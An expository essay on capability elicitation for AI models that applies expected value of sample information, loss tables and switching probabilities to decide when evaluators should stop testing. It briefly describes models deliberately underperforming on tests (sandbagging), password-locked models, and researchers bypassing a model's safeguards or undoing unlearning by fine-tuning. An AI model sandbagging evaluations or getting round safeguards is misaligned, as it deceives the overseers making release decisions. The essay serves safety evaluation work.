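# Expected value of sample information as a stopping rule for AI capability elicitation

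## Capability elicitation and the value of information

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Developers and government testers do it mainly before a release, when they need to know whether a model has a hazardous capability, meaning one that would cause serious harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. An example is the ability to break into computer networks without human help. Elicitation takes money and time, and there is nearly always something else to try, so testers have to decide when to stop. They can use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to estimate the value of a piece of information before collecting it and compare that value with the money and time needed to collect it.

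### What a round of elicitation can consist of

Asking a model a plain question is a poor test of what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual ways to do better. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and keep the best one. They can also run it inside an agent scaffold, which is software that has the model work through a task in repeated steps, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, add fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

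A round is one unit of this effort, with a known method and cost, after which the evaluator may stop. It could be a week of prompt writing, a fine-tuning run on fifty expert demonstrations, or a repeat of the whole test with ten times as many tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and their number is the usual measure of how much computing a test uses.

A model may have a capability even if a round of elicitation fails to produce it. METR separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures are easy to fix. Examples are a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the model's budget unused. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix, though the cause may still be poor tooling rather than a limit of the model. METR had not tested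 these categories experimentally when it proposed them, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

Still, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) provides experimental evidence for the general point. The researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew the models had abilities that ordinary prompts failed to show. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to recover these abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow domain. Where the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the quality of answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) often worked too, though less reliably. The researchers acknowledge that artificial locks may differ from failures that arise naturally.

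A small computing budget can hide an ability just as well. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested leading models at budgets from low to very high. About 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity suite were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. No model could finish a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. The effect varies by field. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

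A failed elicitation round is evidence that the model lacks the capability, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the round was to succeed if the model had it.

### The question of when to stop

If failing to elicit a capability never proves that the model lacks it, a cautious evaluator could keep testing indefinitely, but the cost prevents this. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, and slow evaluations leave less time to fix the problems they find. AISI describes choosing a budget for cyber tests as a trade-off between underestimating the model and paying for unproductive tokens. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, AISI stopped at 100 million tokens while performance was still improving, and said it expected further gains with more tokens.

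The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for AI developers as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. An evaluator who meets that standard must still decide whether another round of elicitation is worth the resources.

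### Expected loss and Bayesian updating

The ideas needed to estimate the value of a round of elicitation are easier to see in an example without AI. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave one in a 1931 paper, to which Torsell (2024) draws renewed attention in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In the example, a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather.

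Suppose he puts the probability of rain at 0.3. If he travels and it rains, he wastes a $40 fare. If he stays at home and the day is fine, he misses a $60 profit. Each loss is the difference between his result and the best he could have done in that weather. The expected loss from a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

| | Fine (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected loss |
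|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | $0 | $40 | $12 |
| Stay at home | $60 | $0 | $42 |

He should travel. Suppose he can first consult a forecaster who predicts rain on 80% of the days that turn out wet, but also on 10% of the days that turn out fine. Out of 100 such Sundays, 30 are wet, and the forecaster predicts rain on 24 of them. The other 70 are fine, and the forecaster predicts rain on 7 of them. A prediction of rain therefore comes true 24 times in 31, so the photographer should raise his probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.77. After a prediction of fine weather, rain comes 6 times in 69, so he should lower it to about 0.09.

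This revision is Bayesian updating. The probability before the evidence is the prior, the probability after it is the posterior, and Bayes's theorem connects them:

P(rain | prediction) = P(prediction | rain) × P(rain) / P(prediction)

### What perfect and imperfect information are worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding. A photographer who knew Sunday's weather would never lose anything, so perfect information would save him the whole $12 he now expects to lose. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from seeing one imperfect result before deciding, without subtracting the cost of that result.

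The EVSI of the forecast depends on what the photographer would do after each prediction. If the forecast is for rain, he stays at home, which costs him $60 on 7 Sundays in 100. If it is for fine weather, he travels, which costs him $40 on 6 Sundays in 100. His losses total $660 over 100 Sundays, or $6.60 per Sunday. The forecast therefore cuts his expected loss from $12 to $6.60, so its EVSI is $5.40. He should buy it at $3 but not at $8.

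Let a be the act chosen, θ the unknown state of the world and x the test result. E means the expectation, or probability-weighted average, and minₐ means the smallest value that any available act achieves.

EVPI = minₐ E[loss(a, θ)] − E[ minₐ loss(a, θ) ]

EVSI = minₐ E[loss(a, θ)] − E[ minₐ E[loss(a, θ) | x] ]

Both formulas start from the expected loss of the best choice made now. EVPI subtracts the average loss of someone who chooses knowing θ, and EVSI subtracts the average loss of someone who chooses knowing only x. No test can be worth more than the EVPI, so it is useful to check first whether a test costs more than that. If it does, the test is not worth running, however accurate it is.

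### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it is worthless

EVSI is never negative. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this result in the 1920s but did not publish it, and the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967. The act that looks best now is still available after the test, so whatever the result, the best act then has an expected loss no higher than that of the original act. The same holds when these losses are averaged over the possible results, weighted by probability. The original act's average equals its expected loss today, because the posteriors average back to the prior (here, 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.09 is 0.3, apart from rounding). Choosing after the test therefore has an expected loss no higher than choosing now.

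The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state that information has zero value if and only if it never leads to a different final choice. Suppose a photographer puts the probability of rain at 0.3 and will travel unless it exceeds 0.6. He consults a weak forecaster, who predicts rain on half of wet days and on 30% of fine ones. A prediction of rain raises his probability only to about 0.42, so he would travel whatever the forecaster predicted. He learns something about the weather, but the forecast has no value for his decision. In the same way, a round of elicitation has no value for a release decision if the developer would make the same choice whatever the results.

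Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that information counts as "free" here only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity. They add that the guarantee holds only in expectation, since a particular tip may mislead. The proof also assumes, as Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, that the test does not alter the thing being tested, and that the decision maker expects to update correctly and then act on the result. Skyrms illustrates the first of these assumptions with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello is sure that a vital match is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

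Philosophers have found cases outside these limits. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is, and so has good reason to choose a book without that knowledge. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of those three are even. The glance makes the wrong answer look more likely, so someone about to bet on whether the number is odd or even should not look. Ahmed and Salow admit that this account of the observer's evidence is open to dispute.

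For elicitation, Skyrms's conditions matter more than the puzzles. A round that leaks a working attack method causes harm that should be counted against the value of the round's information. An organisation gets no value from looking for an alarming result that it would ignore.

### Where the method came from

The standard treatment is Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Both taught at Harvard Business School. In an interview with Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, Raiffa recalled that Schlaifer, a classical historian by training, had to take over the school's statistics course and found that the textbooks did not address a businessman's main problem, making decisions under uncertainty. Raiffa's typical problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown. On this view, the purpose of sampling is to improve a decision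 that has economic stakes.

In their analysis, the decision maker first chooses an experiment, with "no experiment" as one of the options, and chance determines the result. The decision maker then chooses a final act, and chance reveals the true state. To solve the problem, the decision maker works backwards, finding the best act after each possible result and then using the values of those acts to choose the experiment. Schlaifer used "pre-posterior" for the distribution of a posterior estimate that has not yet been computed. Valuing a sample before drawing it, as the photographer valued the forecast before hearing it, became known as preposterior analysis.

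In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard explained the value of perfect information by imagining a clairvoyant who could reveal any unknown quantity, and asking how much a decision maker should pay for the answer. He argued against using Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, to set this price, because it depends only on probabilities and ignores consequences. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Howard observed, then news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure.

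Howard's example was a company bidding for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Suppose the company's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between $0 and $2 million. On Shannon's measure, the uncertainty about the rival bid is one bit greater because its range is twice as wide. Without further information, the company should bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing the rival bid would let the company bid just below it whenever it expected to profit, which would double the expected profit. Knowing its own cost would add only about $10,000. Information about the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as information about the cost, a ratio that can't be calculated from Shannon's measure alone.

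The distinction still matters for AI testing. *Knowing When to Stop* treats stopping as a problem of maximising the expected information gain from the next observation, although it also recommends directing the saved effort to where it is most relevant to safety. Information gain is a reasonable target for obtaining accurate scores across many tasks. Howard's objection applies to release decisions, where missing a hazardous capability may do far more harm than imposing a needless restriction.

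### The stopping rule and its inputs

Applied to elicitation, the rule is to run another round while the expected loss it would avert, by revealing a hazardous capability in time to change the release decision, exceeds the cost of the round. The expected loss averted is the round's EVSI. An evaluator can apply the rule to the next round alone (the myopic version) or to a plan of several rounds with the option to stop after each (the non-myopic version). In its basic form the calculation needs five inputs:

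- **h**, the hazard probability: the evaluator's current probability that the model has a hazardous capability not yet revealed.
- **s**, the sensitivity of a round: the chance that the round reveals the capability if the model has it.
- **L**, the loss: the expected harm from releasing a model that has the capability without extra safeguards.
- **K**, the safeguard cost: what it costs to restrict, delay or protect the model.
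- **c**, the cost of a round: everything given up to run it, including compute, staff time, delay and any harm the test may cause.

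## Writing down the decision that elicitation informs

Two of the five inputs, the loss L and the safeguard cost K, describe the consequences of a choice. An evaluator can't estimate them until someone has written down who will make the choice, what the options are, and when the choice has to be made.

### The decision maker, the options and the date

The people who test a model are often not the people who release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. L and K depend on whose decision the evaluator is modelling, because that determines whose losses count. A company that considers only its own revenue and legal liability will arrive at a smaller L than a government that considers harm to everyone.

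Sometimes there is more than one decision maker. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable and said it disagreed with the order, but it complied. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer.

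The options to write down are the terminal decisions, meaning the choices available once elicitation stops, so "test some more" is not one of them. The decision date matters because a result that arrives later can't change the decision unless it is reversible. A developer can often postpone the date, but the delay then counts toward the cost of the elicitation round.

### The loss table and the switching probability

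In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of dollars. A developer must decide by the end of the month whether to release a model normally or restrict it. If the model has a hazardous capability, normal release leads to an expected loss of 1,000. Restricting the model prevents all of that loss, but costs 100 whether or not the model has the capability.

| | Capability present (probability h) | Capability absent (probability 1 − h) | Expected loss |
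|---|---|---|---|
| Release normally | L = 1,000 | 0 | 1,000h |
| Restrict | K = 100 | K = 100 | 100 |

Restricting is the better choice when its expected loss is lower:

K < hL, which is the same as h > K/L

The switching probability, q*, is the ratio K/L, which here is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Meteorologists call it the cost-loss ratio and use it to decide when a forecast of bad weather justifies a precaution.

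This table gives total losses, while the photographer's table gives only the loss beyond what the right choice would have incurred. Both lead to the same choice. Measured the photographer's way, a needless restriction is a loss of 100, and a mistaken release is a loss of 900 because the right choice would still have lost 100. Releasing is then better when 900h is less than 100(1 − h), which again means h is below 0.1.

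Only the ratio of K to L affects which option is better. A developer who can't say whether a missed capability would cost $1 billion or $3 billion may still be fairly sure that it would be about ten times as bad as a needless restriction. The absolute amounts matter when the developer compares the value of a round with its price.

Suppose the evaluator puts h at 0.05. Releasing has an expected loss of 50 and restricting has a loss of 100, so without further testing the developer should release. The evaluator would then run another round to look for a reason to restrict. If the evaluator finds the capability, the developer restricts instead. If the evaluator finds nothing, h falls further below 0.1 and the developer releases as planned.

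At h = 0.20, releasing has an expected loss of 200, so the developer should restrict by default. Finding the capability would only confirm that choice. Testing can change the decision only by clearing the model for release, which requires enough failed attempts to find the capability, with sensitive enough methods, to bring h below 0.1.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, because failed elicitation rounds never prove that the capability is absent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Some developers nevertheless assume a capability is present unless they can rule it out. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated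 models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

### What "has the capability" means

The hazard probability has to be the probability of a clearly defined event. "The model can carry out cyberattacks" is too vague, since almost any model can give some help with some attack. A usable definition specifies who could get the dangerous performance out of the model, with what budget, and by what date.

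Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers for descriptions of the people who might misuse a model in cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no such person. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The AI company Magic more specifically described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing.

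Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. These affect how testers should score a model. For example, one success in a hundred attempts counts as a capability only if the attacker could make a hundred attempts and recognise the one that worked.

The definition of the attacker can determine the default by itself. Suppose the attacker is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and $10,000. This roughly matches the second-lowest of five categories that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses for threats to model security. The evaluator might put the probability that such a person could use the model to disable a hospital network at 0.05. For an expert team with a year and $1 million, the evaluator might put it at 0.20. With L and K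 unchanged, the developer should release the model under the first definition and restrict it under the second. In practice, L would also need to change, since a team and a lone attacker would probably do different amounts of damage.

The definition should include a date, which is easy to leave out, and should cover the whole period for which the release decision will stand. An ability that nobody can elicit from a model this month may be possible to elicit next year with better software for running AI agents.

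### When elicitation bounds the risk

Once the evaluator has settled on a definition, the tests have to match it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains what this requires. It describes elicitation as a procedure for putting an upper bound on how well a model might perform in a particular deployment. The testers substitute a "bounding adversary" for the people or model they are worried about, and the bound holds only if this substitute is at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

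Redwood separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become if something in deployment "unlocks" behaviour that did not appear in testing. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging) and then perform at full strength in deployment.

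For human adversaries, the argument is mostly a comparison of labour and skill. Redwood gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the whole pool of lone-wolf terrorists. If the team can't get the dangerous performance out of the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

Bounding the model's own behaviour takes a longer argument. If the testers rely on prompting, they would normally use a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse requests. They then need to list the ways it might still underperform, argue that the training removed most of them, and give separate reasons to think the rest are unlikely. If they rely on fine-tuning, they need to argue that any underperformance on the test would also show up on the training tasks, that the training penalises it, and that the penalty is enough to remove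 it. Any of these steps can fail. For example, human graders may not recognise work better than their own, or the model may avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make a similar distinction. They think developers may be able to justify assuming adequate elicitation for misuse by people, particularly if testers can fine-tune the model while the public can only use it through a monitored service. For harm that a model causes autonomously, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and they say it is unclear how anyone could show this. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions. In the loss table, misuse and autonomous harm are separate hazards, each with its own h. A month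 of failed attempts by a skilled red team is good evidence about misuse by less skilled people but may be weak evidence about sandbagging.

Redwood limits its argument to a stationary deployment, where the model and its environment stay fixed. Real deployments change as people invent better tools and training methods. As long as the model stays secure on the developer's own servers, the developer can treat the deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeat the tests in each. This does not work once anyone can download the model, because the developer would need a bounding adversary for everyone who might work on it in future. Redwood doubts that a developer could produce one for "the entirety of the ML research community".

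### Releases that can and cannot be reversed

In the basic table, release is final. But the developer may be able to correct a mistake with a hosted model, which customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Suppose the developer would notice the hazard and withdraw the model after 300 of harm, and that withdrawing it and adding safeguards would add another 100 to the loss. The loss from releasing a hazardous model then falls from 1,000 to 400, and q* rises from 0.1 to 0.25. At h = 0.20, the developer should now release.

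This depends on monitoring catching the problem in time. If it catches only half of such cases, and the rest incur the full loss of 1,000, the expected loss from releasing a hazardous model is 700. The switching probability is then about 0.14, so at h = 0.20 the developer should restrict after all.

Withdrawing a model by mistake also does harm. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Access returned on 1 July with a new filter, which flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic's account is right, customers lost the model for nearly three weeks over a minor finding. The chance of such a withdrawal adds an expected loss to releasing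 even a harmless model, so the zero in the table is too low.

A staged release divides the decision into several, each with its own loss table. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restored the two models, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos before the general public got Fable back. Suppose a developer is considering a first stage limited to vetted partners. This stage would cause a harm of 50 if the model is hazardous, and keeping the partners out would forfeit benefits of 10. The switching probability for the stage is therefore 10/50, or 0.2. At h = 0.15 the developer should let the partners in but not the public, for whom q* is still 0.1. The partners' findings then change h before the public decision, so the stage also works as a round of elicitation.

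Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are at the other extreme. A developer that discovers a hazard in a closed model can patch or withdraw it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that open weights can spread quickly and irreversibly. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, for two weeks of safety work while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks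 of testing can improve the estimate of h, but it does not reduce the loss if the estimate is wrong.

Suppose permanent availability raises the loss from 1,000 to 2,500. The table below compares the three cases, assuming the developer of the hosted model always notices the hazard.

| Form of release | Loss if capability present | Cost of restricting | q* | Better choice at h = 0.05 | Better choice at h = 0.20 |
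|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, withdrawn when the hazard appears | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | Release | Release |
| Basic example | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | Release | Restrict |
| Open weights | 2,500 | 100 | 0.04 | Restrict | Restrict |

Open release probably raises h as well as L, because more people can work on the model, and for longer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. One capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for users who lack that skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful uses before releasing them. Performance improved, especially in biology, but on average stayed below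 that of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The test reflects the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

Tse and colleagues conclude that open models may need lower capability thresholds than closed ones. The loss table supports this only if openness raises L by a larger proportion than it raises K. Withholding weights also forfeits benefits listed in the framework, including outside scrutiny, safety research and private use on local machines. If forfeiting them raised the loss from restricting to 250, q* would return to 0.1. L should also include only the harm that this release adds. A model that matches what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds little, though Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases.

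### When restriction prevents only part of the loss

So far, restricting the model has prevented all of the harm, but most real safeguards don't. Let e be the share of the loss that the restriction prevents. The expected loss from restricting is then K + (1 − e)hL, and restricting is better when:

h > K/(eL)

With e = 0.8, the switching probability in the basic example rises from 0.1 to 0.125. With e = 0.4, it rises to 0.25, so at h = 0.20 the developer would do better to release normally, with an expected loss of 200, than to use the safeguard, with an expected loss of 220 including its cost. If e is 0.1 or less, the safeguard is never worth its cost, even when the developer is certain that the model is hazardous. A switching probability that is high because e is low means that the safeguard is poor value, not that the model is safer, and the developer should look for a better safeguard.

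The right value of e depends on the form of release and on the attacker. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's new filter blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure can't serve as e, because it covers only one technique, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses.

Safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although many users lack the skill or the incentive to do so. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. So e may be close to zero against a capable attacker if an open model's only protection is its safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) offer a more durable protection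 by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. But a developer has to do this before training, so it is not an option for a finished model awaiting release.

### Choosing among three actions

Many developers can choose an intermediate option between normal release and full restriction. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, which correspond to full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Anthropic offered the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners.

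A third action adds a row to the table. Suppose safeguards cost 40 and prevent 75% of the loss, and withholding the model costs 100 and prevents all of it.

| | Capability present | Capability absent | Expected loss at h = 0.05 | Expected loss at h = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release normally | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Release with safeguards | 290 | 40 | 52.5 | 90 |
| Withhold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

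There are now two switching probabilities. Safeguards become better than normal release when 40 + 250h is less than 1,000h, or h is above about 0.053. Withholding becomes better than safeguards when h is above 0.24. If the safeguards cost 80 instead of 40, one of the other two actions would be better at every value of h, and the developer could drop the safeguards row.

With the third action available, finding the capability at h = 0.20 also changes the developer's decision. With two actions it made no difference, because the developer was going to restrict the model anyway. Now the developer's default at h = 0.20 is to release with safeguards. If a round finds the capability, the expected loss from that choice rises to 290, and the developer should withhold the model instead, which lowers the loss by 190, to 100.

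## Calculating what one more round is worth

The value of one more round depends on the default, the option the developer would choose without further testing. The simplest case assumes that there are no false positives, so a successful round proves that the model has the capability.

### When release is the default

At h = 0.05 the developer would release the model, with an expected loss of hL, or 50. If the evaluator runs a round first, there are three possibilities:

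- The model has the capability and the round reveals it (probability hs). The developer restricts the model and loses K.
- The model has the capability and the round misses it (probability h(1 − s)). The developer releases the model and loses L.
- The model lacks the capability (probability 1 − h). The developer releases the model and loses nothing.

The value of the round is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it:

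EVSI = hL − [hsK + h(1 − s)L] = hs(L − K)

One more round is worth the chance that it reveals the capability, multiplied by the saving if it does. The saving is L − K rather than L because a developer who finds the capability still has to pay for the restriction. In the example, the chance is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, and the saving is 900, so the round is worth 13.5. It costs 5, so the evaluator should run it.

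The figure of 13.5 is an average over a 98.5% chance that the round changes nothing and a 1.5% chance that it saves 900. In *Beyond expected values*, Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) propose reporting this spread along with the EVSI, including the standard deviation (about 109 here) and the probability that the result will have no value for the decision. They suggest that a high probability of no value might deter a risk-averse decision maker from testing. That makes some sense for their subject, urgent conservation decisions, where a wasted survey can delay a rescue. It is a poor reason to skip a round of elicitation, because the round, like insurance, usually changes nothing but reduces the risk of the outcome a risk-averse developer most wants to avoid, the loss of 1,000.

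### Updating after each failure

By Bayes's theorem, a failed round lowers the hazard probability to:

h' = h(1 − s) / (1 − hs)

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have the capability and the round would reveal it in 15 of them. That leaves 35 models with the capability among the 985 where the round reveals nothing, so h' is about 0.036. The evaluator then puts this new probability into the same formula to value the next round.

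| Round | h before the round | Value of the round | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 13.5 | 5 | Run |
| 2 | 0.036 | 9.6 | 5 | Run |
| 3 | 0.025 | 6.8 | 5 | Run |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.8 | 5 | Stop |

The evaluator stops after three failures, with h near 1.8%. The evaluator can calculate the stopping point in advance by setting the value of a round equal to its cost, which gives h = c/[s(L − K)], or 5/270 ≈ 0.0185 here. The table assumes that each new round has a 0.3 chance of revealing the capability even though the earlier rounds missed it. This is optimistic if the rounds use similar methods.

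Following this policy from the start has an expected cost of about 35.2, compared with 50 for releasing the model untested. The rounds cost 14.80 on average, slightly less than 15 because an early success ends the testing. Restricting the model after a success adds 3.28, and the harm from capabilities that all three rounds miss adds 17.15. Stopping after two failures would give a total of 37.0, and running a fourth round would give 35.4.

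Nearly half of the 35.2 is harm that the testing fails to prevent. The evaluator accepts it because another round would cost slightly more than the harm it would prevent on average.

### When restriction is the default

At h = 0.20 the developer would restrict the model, with a loss of 100, and only a failed round could change that choice. If h' is still above q* after the failure, the developer restricts anyway and the round has no value. If h' is below q*, the developer releases the model, with an expected loss of h'L. Subtracting the expected loss with the round from K gives:

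EVSI = max(0, (1 − hs)K − h(1 − s)L)

The first term is the safeguard cost that the developer avoids by releasing after a failure. The second is the expected harm from capabilities that the round missed.

With s = 0.3, the first term is 94 and the second is 140, so the round is worth nothing. A single failure would lower h only from 0.20 to about 0.15, still above the switching probability of 0.1. The same round at the same price was worth 13.5 when the evaluator was less suspicious of the model.

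A more sensitive round has positive value once s exceeds about 0.56. It is worth 8 at s = 0.6 and 62 at s = 0.9. A developer who expects to restrict a model and hopes to clear it should therefore look for a strong test before running a weak one. Several weak rounds together could also justify clearing the model, since three failures in a row would lower h to 0.08, but valuing them requires looking more than one round ahead.

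The second formula can be rearranged as hs(L − K) − (hL − K), or zero if that is negative. So when restriction is the default, the value of the round is the value given by the first formula minus how much worse it is to release the model now than to restrict it now.

Together, the formulas give the range of hazard probabilities in which a round is worth its cost. In the example, that range is 0.0185 to 0.130. Outside it, the developer should stop testing and release if the probability is lower or restrict if it is higher, at least if only one round is available.

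Doctors have used the same reasoning since Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described it in 1980. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain the two limits. Below the "test threshold", even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the "test-treatment threshold", even a negative result would not justify withholding it. They cite estimates for HIV patients in hospital with possible tuberculosis. Without a test, doctors would treat an unstable patient once the probability of tuberculosis reached 3.4%, and testing makes sense between 0.08% and 23%. They would treat a stable patient without a test only once the probability reached 79.6%, and testing makes sense between 8.2% and 97%. The range moves with the switching probability, so an evaluator can't tell from h alone whether a model needs more testing.

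These medical ranges leave out the cost of the test. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) includes that cost and any harm the test does to the patient, and shows that both narrow the range. Its formulas give the same limits of 0.0185 and 0.130 for the elicitation example.

### Why elicitation is never worth more than the safeguards

A developer who knew for certain whether the model had the capability would restrict it only when necessary, for an expected loss of hK. The value of perfect information is the difference between this and the expected loss from the default:

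EVPI = min(h(L − K), (1 − h)K)

The first term applies when release is the default and the second when restriction is.

| h | Default | EVPI | Value of one round (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Release | 9 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | Release | 45 | 13.5 |
| 0.10 | Either | 90 | 27 |
| 0.13 | Restrict | 87 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | Restrict | 80 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Restrict | 50 | 0 |

Both values peak at the switching probability, where the developer has no reason to prefer either option. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites proofs of similar results for a broader class of two-action decisions. Uncertainty about whether a model is hazardous does not by itself make information valuable. At h = 0.50 the evaluator is as uncertain as possible, but restriction is so clearly the better choice that even perfect information is worth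 less than at h = 0.10.

The EVPI peaks at K(1 − K/L), or 90. It can't exceed K, because a developer can always pay K to avoid the whole loss. The EVPI limits the expected saving from a whole programme of elicitation as well as from a single round. If each round costs 5, a plan that takes more than 18 rounds on average will cost more than it saves on average, whatever methods it uses.

The argument depends on the restriction preventing the whole loss. Suppose instead that it prevents 80%, so a hazardous model still causes harm of 200 after the developer has paid 100 to restrict it. If the developer can do nothing about the remaining harm, learning whether the model is hazardous does not reduce it, and the EVPI stays below K. But finding a capability often shows the developer how to guard against it. Suppose the developer could remove the remaining harm for another 20, but only after seeing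 how the model produces the dangerous result.

At h = 0.20, restricting without further testing has an expected loss of 100 + 0.2 × 200, or 140. With perfect information, the developer would lose 120 if the model had the capability and nothing if it didn't, for an expected loss of 24. The EVPI is therefore 116, which is more than K. It grows with the harm that remains after restriction, so if L were 5,000 and the restriction still prevented 80% of it, the EVPI would be 276. Before using K to limit the testing budget, an evaluator should ask whether a discovery would only help decide whether to restrict the model or would also make the restriction work better.

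### What a larger loss does to the answer

In the basic example, greater possible harm justifies more testing only up to a point. The table below keeps h at 0.05 and changes L.

| L | q* | Default | Value of the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.200 | Release | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | Release | 13.5 |
| 1,500 | 0.067 | Release | 21.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | Either | 28.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.040 | Restrict | 11.0 |
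| 3,000 | 0.033 | Restrict | 0 |

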